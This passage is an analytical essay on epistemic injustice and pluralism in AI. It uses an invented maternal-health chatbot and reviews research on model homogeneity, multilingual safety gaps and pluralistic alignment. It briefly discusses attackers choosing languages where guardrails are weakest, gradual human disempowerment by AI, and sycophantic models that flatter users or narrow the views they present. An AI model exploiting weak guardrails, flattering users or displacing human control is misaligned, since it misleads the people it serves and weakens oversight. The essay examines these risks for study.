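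Four questions from one person are weak evidence about ChatGPT's defaults and no evidence that Akan people are losing these concepts. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to follow Akan users over time. It is also hard to say what ChatGPT should have done. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which examines Mollema's definition, finds it unclear how developers should conceive or create the alternative. For example, a chatbot that guessed from a user's name that she wanted an answer about *okra* could easily offend a Ghanaian biologist.

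In another of Mollema's examples, reporters asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, and it wouldn't answer. That looks like deliberate censorship, which someone could reverse by changing a rule, whereas Western concepts would still dominate the training data even if no one wanted them to.

### Can a model be a prejudiced hearer?

Fricker's account is hardest to apply when a person tells a model something and the model discounts it. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas describes language models as "automated statistical mirrors" that have no moral beliefs. If that is right, a model can reflect other people's contempt for village midwives without feeling any. Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers" because they handle information to produce knowledge but don't understand it.

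Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask whether a model's outputs work *as if* it recognised users as people who know things, so they don't have to decide whether the model has a mind. A tester could therefore check whether the maternal-health chatbot's advice takes account of a midwife's report.

This approach can reveal a problem, but it doesn't identify who did wrong. An automatic soap dispenser that can't detect dark skin works as if it were ignoring some people, but nobody blames the dispenser. The people who design, buy and rely on such machines are better candidates for blame.

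### The case for blaming developers

The person who wrote the chatbot's guardrail assumed that village midwives know nothing, and judged their word worthless months before any of them typed a message. The software then applied that judgement every time a midwife wrote. Fricker's account applies here with little change, because a prejudiced person gives a speaker too little credibility, even though the two never meet.

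The case is stronger if the developers know about the problem. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus uses the term *wilful hermeneutical ignorance* for continuing to misunderstand a group's experience after its members have explained it. Kay and colleagues apply the term to the creators of AI systems, who may be slow to notice or correct such failures even when they see the evidence. If the midwives complained and the contractor kept the guardrail, the contractor could no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem.

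People who rely on a system can also be at fault. Kay and colleagues mention a prisoner whose bid for parole failed because of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. He gave human supervisors evidence for his case but remained in prison. The supervisors could have listened to him, so a theory that blamed only the program or the company that made it would excuse them too easily.

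But often nobody makes such a judgement. Suppose the contractor had written no rule about midwives, and the model had learned to discount them from thousands of web pages that mention midwives alongside superstition. The contractor may never have thought about midwives. It was arguably negligent, because it could have tested the chatbot with midwives. But developers can be negligent about any fault, so negligence doesn't explain what is distinctive about a wrong that prejudice causes, which Fricker's theory is supposed to explain.

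### The case for a structural injustice

Hermeneutical injustice doesn't need a prejudiced hearer, so it is easier to extend to machines. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling isolates people from one another, which they call *epistemic fragmentation*. If an algorithm shows each person something different, people can't easily compare their experiences, so they may not notice a shared problem or find a word for it.

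The concept of sexual harassment spread partly because women compared their experiences and found they had the same problem. In the invented district, each woman who tells the chatbot about her despair after childbirth privately receives tips on sleeping better, and she may not learn that others got the same reply. Milano and Prunkl wrote about profiling rather than chatbots, so this is a possibility to investigate, not one of their findings.

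A concept can also exist in a community without reaching the people who need it. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by interviewing ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan. The country had legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, six months after voters rejected it in a referendum. The researchers found that hermeneutical injustice was common online, especially when algorithms hid supportive accounts or when people weren't confident they could make others understand them.

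Chen and colleagues then designed a chatbot called Queerbot to give people more *hermeneutical autonomy*, the ability to find and use the concepts they need to describe their own lives. It draws on a collection of relevant material and has four modes: reflection, validation, discussion and allyship. Eight people took part in design workshops, and they wanted a collaborator that would help them speak for themselves rather than a proxy. Eleven people tried the prototype and reported that it helped them reinterpret hostile posts and explore their identities.

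The study tests AI as a remedy and doesn't show that language models cause hermeneutical injustice. It also can't establish lasting benefits, because only 11 people tried a prototype. But it is evidence against the idea that chatbots inevitably replace a community's concepts with the majority's, since developers can build a chatbot around the community's own material.

The broadest support for the structural explanation comes from language. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared how strong 7,613 living languages are offline with how much of each is online. They measured a language's *vitality* by its number of first-language speakers and a standard scale that covers, among other things, whether parents pass it on to their children. They measured its *digitality* by its presence in Wikipedia, a huge archive of web pages, an archive of language materials,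 and the datasets and models on Hugging Face. Subtracting vitality from digitality gives a *representation score*, which is negative for languages with less online than their offline strength would suggest.

Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that matter most for training language models, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large online presence. Khanna and Li call languages with high vitality and low digitality "Invisible Giants". They find these languages mainly in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Indigenous regions of the Americas, and trace the pattern to colonial rule and later investment decisions. A model trained on this material can serve Javanese speakers badly even if nobody at the AI company looks down on them.

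Khanna and Li's totals need more caution than their examples. They class 27% of languages as Invisible Giants, 33% as strong both offline and online, 36% as weak on both and 6% as having only an online presence, which adds up to 102%. They also say that they divided the languages at the median, but their figures put 60% above the median for vitality, which is impossible. They describe the Invisible Giants as having almost no digital presence, but their definition requires only that it be below the median. The study also measures the material available for training, not what models do with it.

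The structural explanation doesn't necessarily free a ministry from responsibility, because a duty to repair something needn't depend on having caused it. The ministry may not have caused the shortage of text in the district's language, but it chose to use the chatbot there and can pay for recordings to help reduce that shortage, provided that the people who make them agree to that use.

### The case for an accuracy gap

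A sceptic could accept most of these examples and say that they are simply errors that affect some groups more than others. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026), by an independent researcher, treats diagnostic tools that lack data on some groups as a source of hermeneutical injustice, but one of its examples gives the sceptic some support. Software misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men because most of its training data came from men. That is unfair and dangerous, but the women weren't trying to tell the software anything, and medicine already had the concept of liver disease. If retraining the software on balanced data closed the gap, the theory of epistemic injustice would have nothing left to explain.

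The sceptic can also argue that misunderstanding someone is different from disbelieving them. Khanna and Li argue that a system which handles Swahili less well than English effectively treats a Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But a doctor who speaks poor Swahili can trust a patient completely and still misunderstand her. She may be no better off than if the doctor had disbelieved her, but the remedy is an interpreter. A doctor who understood her and dismissed what she said would need to examine their own prejudice.

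An accuracy gap doesn't account for every case, though. Two chatbots could be equally good at identifying dangerous pregnancies, even if one uses the midwives' reports while the other ignores them because of a rule about village midwives and gets the same information from clinic records. If the second chatbot's developers wrong the midwives, accuracy scores can't detect that injustice.

To separate disbelief from misunderstanding, a tester could give a model the same report several times, changing only the speaker's dialect or stated identity. The tester would then check whether the model restates the report correctly and whether its advice takes the report into account. If it restates every version correctly but gives some speakers' reports less weight, misunderstanding can't be the explanation. A 2021 study that Kay and colleagues cite found that African American users had difficulty controlling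 voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke. The study, which predates current chatbots, is evidence of misunderstanding in speech recognition.

A sycophantic chatbot would pass such tests, because it would agree with everyone and so give every speaker the same credibility. But a chatbot that agrees with a midwife to please her isn't taking her knowledge seriously, and its agreement would be dangerous if she were wrong.

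### A formula for lost credibility

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure some of these wrongs. They define an *epistemic deficit* as the distance between the ideal amount of something that people need as knowers and the amount they actually have:

Δ = |I* − I|

Here I* is the ideal condition and I is the actual one. For testimonial injustice, I* is the speaker's reliability and I is the credibility she receives. For hermeneutical injustice, I* is the shared concepts that should be available to her and I is the part of them she can use.

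Suppose the maternal-health chatbot gives each of two nurses and two midwives a credibility score from 0 to 1. An auditor measures each woman's reliability as the share of her earlier reports that proved correct.

| Speaker | Reliability | Credibility given | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second nurse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| First midwife | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second midwife | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

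The midwives are as reliable as the nurses, but their average deficit is 0.5 and the nurses' is zero.

Quaresmini and colleagues then borrow indices from economics to measure how unevenly a system distributes credibility or other such goods. The best known is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people get more of the total:

G = (sum of |νᵢ − νⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N²m)

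N is the number of people, νᵢ and νⱼ are the amounts that two of them have, and m is the average amount. In the example, the average credibility is 0.6. The differences in credibility within the six pairs of women add up to 2.4, and the formula counts each pair twice, which makes 4.8. The Gini index is therefore 4.8 / (2 × 16 × 0.6), or 0.25. If the chatbot had given each woman the credibility her reliability warranted, the index would have been about 0.03.

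The deficit compares a person's credibility with their reliability, while a Gini index of credibility compares each person's credibility with everyone else's. If one midwife were right only half the time, a score of 0.5 would give her no deficit but would still make the distribution less equal. The Gini index also doesn't depend on who has which score, so it would still be 0.25 if the nurses and midwives swapped scores.

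Quaresmini and colleagues add an index of separation to detect differences between groups. They tried the indices on a simulated social network of 100 people in two equal groups, where a platform boosted the influence of either one group or a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, but boosting one group produced much more separation between the groups. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have preferred the policy that favoured one group. The simulation contained no language model, so it shows how the indices behave, not how much credibility chatbots give people.

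The testimonial formula assumes that the credibility a person deserves equals her reliability, and that someone can measure reliability fairly. If the ministry measured it by how often a woman's reports agreed with the hospital manual, and the second midwife scored 0.2, her deficit would fall from 0.6 to zero even though the chatbot trusted her no more. Quaresmini and colleagues recognise that a poor proxy can hide the harm it is meant to reveal. Reliability can also vary by topic, since a midwife may be right about bleeding and wrong about a herbal remedy. A woman using the chatbot for the first time has no record from which to measure it.

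The formula also doesn't show why a deficit exists. Quaresmini and colleagues count deficits as epistemic injustice only when they are systematic and structured by identity-based prejudice, which an auditor has to establish separately. The formula takes the absolute difference, so it gives the same result for too much trust as for too little. A user who is right 40% of the time and gets a credibility score of 0.9 has a "deficit" of 0.5, larger than the first midwife's. Quaresmini and colleagues describe testimonial injustice as too little credibility and leave excess credibility for later work, so an auditor using the formula now would have to separate the two by hand.

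## Does a plurality of perspectives make AI safer?

An engineer who sees nothing unjust in ignoring the midwives might still want to hear from them, because they may notice dangers that doctors in the capital miss. This is an argument for pluralism, the view that societies should keep several reasonable values or ways of knowing instead of merging them into one. Even someone who defines AI safety narrowly could accept it, but it works only for questions that have a right answer. The best-documented danger is that AI systems give worse medical information and weaker protection in languages other than English, and fixing that may require better engineering more than it requires pluralism.

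### Plurality of what?

People who say that diversity makes AI safer may mean any of five kinds of diversity. A system can have *users* who differ in language, schooling or disability. It can serve people with different *values*, as when some women want to give birth at home and others in a clinic. A country can rely on several *models* with different makers and designs. A research field can include *researchers* with different training and assumptions. A team can include people with different *ways of thinking*, whatever their training.

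A company could serve a hundred languages with one set of rules written by ten engineers from the same university. A ministry could buy models from five companies and find that they all fail on the same questions.

Testing chatbots with neurodivergent people, such as autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia, could reveal faults in how the chatbots handle emergencies and give advice. A woman with dyslexia might misspell "bleeding" so badly that the chatbot doesn't recognise an emergency, and an autistic woman might take "you may want to see someone" as a suggestion she is free to ignore. Neurodivergent researchers might also catch mistakes that their colleagues make, but that is a separate argument, and the misspelled message is not evidence for it. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to which mistakes a particular person will make.

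### The mathematics of shared errors

Suppose N judges each estimate how many of every thousand emergencies the maternal-health chatbot will miss. Their estimates are right on average, but any one may be too high or too low. The variance s² is the average squared error of a judge's estimate. The correlation r measures how strongly two judges tend to err in the same direction, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always make the same error.

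The ministry averages the estimates. To get the variance of that average, add up the N individual variances and the N(N − 1) covariances between different judges, each equal to rs², and divide by N²:

Variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

With five judges, the variance is 0.68s² if r is 0.6 and 0.28s² if r is 0.1. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.6 would still have a variance of just over 0.6s², so five judges whose errors are nearly unrelated would do much better than a hundred whose errors are strongly correlated.

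The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, so it doesn't justify choosing diverse judges regardless of how accurate they are. The five diverse judges could each have about 2.4 times the variance of the similar ones and still match them as a group, but if they were any less accurate, the ministry should prefer the similar experts. The formula also assumes that the judges have no bias in common. If all five rely on clinic records that leave out home births, averaging their judgments won't correct the omission. Differences in evidence, training or method reduce r, but judges from five countries who have all read the same records may not differ in any of these.

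When several reviewers look for a fault, only one of them needs to find it, so they don't need to average their judgments. If five reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, all five will miss a given fault about once in 3,000 times. If they always miss the same faults, the five together will find no more than one of them would alone.

This argument assumes there is a fact to get wrong. The number of emergencies the chatbot misses, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But if one woman most wants her mother beside her at the birth and another most wants a surgeon nearby, neither is mistaken, and a compromise between home and clinic might suit neither. How many women in the district want each is a fact that a poll could estimate, but the poll wouldn't settle what the ministry owes the smaller group. The shared-error formula also doesn't help determine whether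 one system can serve both women, which is a separate problem.

### How alike are language models?

Developers sometimes combine several models or have one check another, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that such combinations may not be truly diverse if the models had similar training. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, taking 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured the similarity of the answers using embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers also used to compare Indian and American writing.

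When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models produced the same nine words, though the same company, Alibaba, made both.

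Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements of answers. Reward models, which predict human approval during preference training, matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Preference training could therefore push a model towards one of several answers that people like equally.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-analyse the main finding and report weaker support for it. They point out that the original paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two sensible answers to one question will look similar by comparison. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had similarity scores above 0.8.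 The original paper's pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly chose a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 answers from the original dataset. The river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%, along with many rarer metaphors. The two-cluster description was wrong, partly because the river was even more dominant than it implied. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

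They also found that changing the instructions can help. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify by idea, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Neither paper estimates the r in the formula. Models can give the same answer without sharing an error, as when they use the same metaphor, which can't be wrong, or agree on the correct dose of a drug. To estimate r, a developer who wants to use five models as independent checks would have to give them questions with known answers and count how often they are wrong together.

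### Do people's ideas narrow too?

Using a chatbot to think of ideas can help each person but reduce the variety of ideas across a group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar things to different people. It also describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

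Safety reviews could miss hazards if chatbots make reviewers' ideas more alike. Suppose five reviewers at the ministry each think of six ways the chatbot could hurt someone, and their lists contain 20 different hazards in total. With a chatbot's help, each reviewer might list ten, but if the lists are nearly the same, the ministry could end up with only 14. No reviewer would notice the loss, because their own list would be longer.

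Similar wording doesn't always mean similar thinking, however. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers increasingly chose 42 as the random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. This joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* was already popular with programmers, and language models seem to have reinforced the habit. The code also became more alike on the surface, but Burtch found no evidence that the programmers' approaches did. This finding may not extend to work such as student essays, where people may have less incentive than contest entrants to find an approach that beats everyone else's.

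### Many models as a firebreak

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for plurality among models in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*. It says that if all AI systems shared the same assumptions and safety settings, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. Systems with different designs and moral outlooks would limit that spread, and if superintelligence ever arrived, many such systems could argue with and restrain one another. The institute would still hold AI systems that perform surgery or other dangerous work to strict professional codes.

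The firebreak argument is convincing for accidents. If every clinic in a country uses the same model and an update makes it miss signs of high blood pressure, every clinic misses them at once. The argument is much less convincing for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model with weak guardrails. If each of 20 models has an independent 5% chance of lacking an important safeguard, the chance that at least one lacks it is about 64%.

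The R Street Institute concludes that governments should avoid imposing one ethical code on all AI systems, and it criticises the EU's AI Act for moving in that direction. Many people who want AI to respect cultures and communities call for more regulation. Both groups appeal to pluralism. However, a market with fifty models could still have none that works in the invented district's language.

### Researchers who disagree

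In May 2023, two research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge organised a workshop on pluralism in the study of existential risk, and 18 attendees later signed a public statement. According to *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, 2023), the signatories disagreed about methods, evidence, politics and even the definition of existential risk. They argued that evidence about such risks is too sparse to show that any single approach is right, so the field should pursue several. They also thought that disagreement produces new ideas, that broad coalitions make political action easier, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is correct. They wanted decisions about which approaches to support to be spread across the community instead of left to a few funders.

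The hedging argument resembles the argument from shared errors. If researchers disagree about how a catastrophe might start, funding several lines of inquiry makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the real danger. The signatories conceded that pluralism would take time and money and make it harder for the field to agree on priorities.

Readers who replied online wanted more detail. One asked which neglected approaches deserved another look and which should stay neglected, and how a community that didn't seek agreement could exclude racists. Another remarked that the field was overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives. Futerman replied that a left–right scale was too simple, but suggested basing a conservative account of existential risk on Edmund Burke's ideas. The questions expose a gap in the statement, because a funder with money for only ten projects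 has to reject others, and hedging doesn't help it decide which.

The statement also does little to support a plurality of values among users. A research team could include an anthropologist, a Burkean and a nuclear war specialist and still recommend that every chatbot follow the same rules.

### Building safety on lasting disagreement

A more ambitious argument starts from conflicts over values. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues criticise the assumption, which they find in much alignment work, that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on the right beliefs and values. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. If it were true, developers could aim AI at whatever everyone would eventually agree on. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose instead to treat disagreement as permanent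 and see what kind of safety follows.

Leibo and colleagues base their answer on how societies already handle disagreement. People who disagree about God or fairness live together with the help of courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise, none of which requires them to agree on basic values. Groups also expect different behaviour, and bluntness that counts as honesty in one place is an insult in another. So Leibo and colleagues judge an AI system by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?"

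Developers can never specify everything people care about, so even a carefully designed system will sometimes act against someone's values. If powerful systems do this often, they may cause social conflict, destroy public trust and provoke badly designed regulation, which would make it harder for governments and companies to manage more dangerous AI. Trying to impose one set of values as correct could add to the conflict by treating everyone who rejects it as mistaken.

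Someone who cares only about catastrophes could accept this reasoning, since it treats respect for differing norms as a way to avoid catastrophes. But it also makes the case for respecting people's norms depend on how much trouble they would cause otherwise. The invented district is small and far from the capital, and the ministry could ignore its midwives without provoking unrest. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a stable order can rest on coercion or on people merely acting as if they agreed, so stability alone wouldn't protect the midwives.

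Compromise also works best between parties who need something from each other. A union and an employer negotiate because a strike would hurt both. An AI system much more capable than people might have no such reason to keep a bargain. Leibo and colleagues say their approach doesn't reduce the concern about power-seeking AI, which they treat as part of the general problem of concentrated power. Preventing that concentration would then be the hardest part of the work, and making AI systems polite in every culture would contribute little to preventing it.

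Leibo and colleagues' view is also hard to combine with the argument from shared errors, which works only if there is a fact that the judges are trying to get right. They mostly reject the distinction between fact and opinion and think that standards of evidence vary between cultures, though they accept that better information can settle some disputes. It can surely settle whether swollen hands and a headache in late pregnancy can signal danger, and a chatbot that adjusted its answer to local opinion could kill someone.

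### Losing influence over culture

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues consider such a loss of human influence an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

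Culture is one of their three main examples. Until now, every story, custom and ideology has needed human minds to invent it and pass it on. This has limited how harmful a lasting culture could be, because a culture that ruined its followers would tend to lose them. AI systems could come to write, recommend and discuss most stories, and act as people's companions. Ideas could then spread because they suited AI systems or the companies that run them, even if they harmed people. Losses in one area would also speed up losses in the others, as when people with less economic power have less say over which culture gets made.

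AI-made songs have to please human listeners as long as those listeners choose what to play. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this check weakens if people earn and spend a shrinking share of the economy's money. That is a forecast about the economy, which experiments on writing assistants can't confirm.

If the forecast is right, damage to culture belongs in AI safety even under the Catastrophic Conception. But the culture at risk is humanity's as a whole. If the district's midwives lost their tradition to a hospital culture run by human doctors in the capital, humanity would have no less influence over culture. Conversely, humanity could lose influence even if every community kept its own songs and recipes, because AI systems could compose the new ones. Having many separate cultures might leave some communities less dependent on AI, which would be a reason to protect those cultures,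 but only if the communities kept making their culture themselves.

### Medical errors and weaker guardrails outside English

The risks to people who don't use English are less speculative. In a 2026 article for the news site Rest of World, Rina Chandran reported that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of about nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" to "intravenous insecticides". *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the passage and compares AI companies' neglect of such users with Facebook's failures in Myanmar.

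The same errors appear in an academic study. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) translated 500 medical sentences into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya with Google Translate. Half came from general health information and half from an American hospital's instructions to patients. Native speakers rated the clinical risk of each translation, and a doctor who spoke both languages checked the ratings. Among the patient instructions, more than 17% of the mistranslations in each language carried a high clinical risk, and others were life-threatening. One translation left out the name of the antibiotic a patient was supposed to take.

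Several translation mistakes would be dangerous in the invented district. Google Translate turned "seizure" into an Amharic word for erosion, and seizures are a complication of dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy. In a sentence about untreated syphilis in mothers, it dropped "adverse" from "adverse birth outcomes", so the translation seemed to mean that syphilis leads to births. Nigatu and colleagues tried rewording the English and translating through a related language first. Neither method reduced the clinical risk when the translation system itself was poor.

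The study doesn't measure how often patients get such errors, because Nigatu and colleagues deliberately included sentences that the system translated badly and favoured ones full of medical terms. They also tested a translation tool, whereas a chatbot that answers directly in Amharic might make fewer or different mistakes.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews recent findings and concludes that guardrails weaken sharply in languages with little training data. This puts everyone at risk, because a person who wants help with a weapon can ask in whichever language has the weakest guardrails.

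*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. It describes a joint test in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partners from other governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protection against attempts to get round a model's guardrails was the weakest of the areas tested, especially outside English. In several languages, automated graders also disagreed substantially with human experts about whether answers were safe. The gaps were largest in Telugu and Japanese. Since plenty of Japanese text is available online, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. A company that relied on such graders could believe its model was safe in a language where it wasn't.

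### Would better language coverage be enough?

Much of this damage has a straightforward remedy that doesn't require pluralism. "Antibiotic" has a correct translation in Tigrinya, and a guardrail against weapons advice should work the same way in every language. A company that wanted everyone to live by one set of values would still have reason to fix both problems. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) traces the gap to shortages of data and resources and to global inequality, and money could reduce at least the shortages.

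The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety tests translated from English can miss harms with no English counterpart, and that the same answer may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. For example, even a perfect translation of an American test for racial bias wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot insults Dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste order. Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali said at a summit in India that most Western models understand little about caste (quoted in *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality*, Outlook Business, 2026).

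To find such faults, companies need testers who know the place as well as the language. That requires a plurality of people and knowledge, but the company can still apply a single standard, such as a rule against demeaning anyone for the family they were born into. Bali wants evaluation methods that work across cultures, and she objects to treating the problem as one that only poorer countries have. A plurality of values becomes necessary when informed local people disagree about what the standard should be, for instance whether a chatbot should discuss contraception with unmarried women.

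Technical fixes also raise the question of who will pay for them. The UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that using AI in other languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for the most important languages and a minimum level of protection for the smallest, with more languages covered when testing whether attackers can get past guardrails. Companies that fear misuse therefore have much more reason to stop a model from giving weapons advice in the district's language than to make sure it can explain high blood pressure in that language.

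*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that this gap comes from what safety institutions choose to measure. They focus on a model's capabilities, while many of the harms in Africa depend on where and how an institution uses the model. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still fail patients in a language that nobody tested. An ordinary safety engineer could see this problem without pluralism, because they would also test a product where people use it. But someone has to tell the engineer that women in the district are using it, and those women may be the only people who know what it gets wrong.

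Better coverage could also worsen the threat to the midwives' tradition. Some women may still go to the midwives because the chatbot garbles their language, and they would have less reason to go once it spoke that language well.

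## Can one system respect perspectives that conflict?

Even if the maternal-health chatbot spoke the district's language perfectly, women there would still want different things from it. Ordinary preference training tends to favor what the majority wants. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, the design of AI systems for people whose values differ, have described three alternatives. A system can present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a perspective that someone chooses, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would. Each works for some purposes and fails badly for others. All three also need a limit on which perspectives to serve, and people disagree about where that limit should be.

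### How 60% becomes 100%

Suppose the contractor's raters compare two answers to a question that has no correct answer, and 60% prefer answer A while 40% prefer B. If the model gives A with probability p, the average share of raters who get the answer they prefer is:

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This share rises with p, so a model that maximises average approval gives A every time and pleases 60% of the raters. A model that matched their split, giving B 40% of the time, would please only 52%.

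In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the model started by giving the two answers equally often, then under the standard formulas it ends up with odds of 1.5^(1/β) in favour of A, where 1.5 is 60 divided by 40 and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time. So how often the model gives the minority's answer depends on a setting that developers usually choose for technical reasons.

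How unfair this is depends on whether the same people lose every time. If a different 40% loses on each question, everyone gets their way fairly often, but if the women who trust the midwives are always in the 40%, they never do. Average approval is 60% in both cases, so we can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that preference training treats disagreement between people as noise. They compared several models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after the models' late-stage training. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, which is zero when each answer is equally common in both. For a small version of Google's Gemma, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. It also rose in almost all the other comparisons.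 The models are old, and the figures don't isolate the effect of preference training because some models had gone through other kinds of late-stage training.

### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Suppose a woman asks the chatbot, "My pregnancy is healthy. Should I have the baby at the clinic or at home?" A survey has found that 60% of women in the district favour the clinic, 30% home with a midwife, and 10% going back to their mother's village. The medical risks of each place don't depend on these preferences, and the chatbot should explain them to everyone.

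*Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues took the name from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The chatbot would describe all three places and why women choose them. That could help a woman who has months to think, but a woman already in labour needs one clear instruction. A list can also make a weak case look as strong as a good one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that a system can cover more views by listing more, including some that nobody holds. If people in the district held three views and the chatbot listed those plus three others, it would cover the whole range, but half its list would be invented. They therefore want testers to measure both how much of the real range a system covers and how much of its list is real.

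*Steerable pluralism* means adapting to a perspective that someone specifies. If the woman says she wants her mother beside her, the chatbot could look for a safe way to arrange that. The main danger is stereotyping. If the contractor's instructions describe users as traditional village women, the model might recommend home births because of how its training data portrays such women, even though most of them prefer the clinic. Its answer would follow the instruction without reflecting the women's views any better. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking a steered model against what members of the group say, and including questions on which different groups agree, because a model that invents differences between groups will get those questions wrong.

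A model can give a correct answer without adopting the right perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the policies of particular organisations. In one domain, models made similarly accurate final decisions even though some followed the policy much better than others. Similarly, a chatbot might recommend the clinic to a woman because the hospital manual recommends it, when her own reason for going would be to get away from her mother-in-law. It would then give her bad advice about whom to bring.

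*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. The chatbot would recommend the clinic to 60% of the women who asked, home to 30% and the mother's village to 10%, more or less at random. Hardly anyone wants medical advice chosen this way. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the approach for simulating populations, such as when a ministry wants to test a questionnaire before sending it to real people. They also warn that a system that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion.

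A model can match a population's overall views and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. Suppose 80% of younger women and 20% of older women favour the clinic. A model that reversed these figures would still match overall support exactly, at 50%, but would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A small overall error can also hide an omission. If the chatbot divided its recommendations 60/40 between clinic and home, it would misplace only a tenth of its answers, but no woman would hear about going to her mother's village.

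The approaches can interfere with each other. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with free-form discussions among people and found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed her own, which the paper attributes to sycophancy. A woman who mentions that she is leaning towards a home birth might then hear less about the clinic, just when that information would be most useful to her.

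The invented chatbot should probably present the range of views while a woman is deciding, then adapt to her decision. It can do both without favouring one answer. The ministry could use the survey's proportions to plan how many midwives and clinic beds the district needs.

### How much of the range do models cover?

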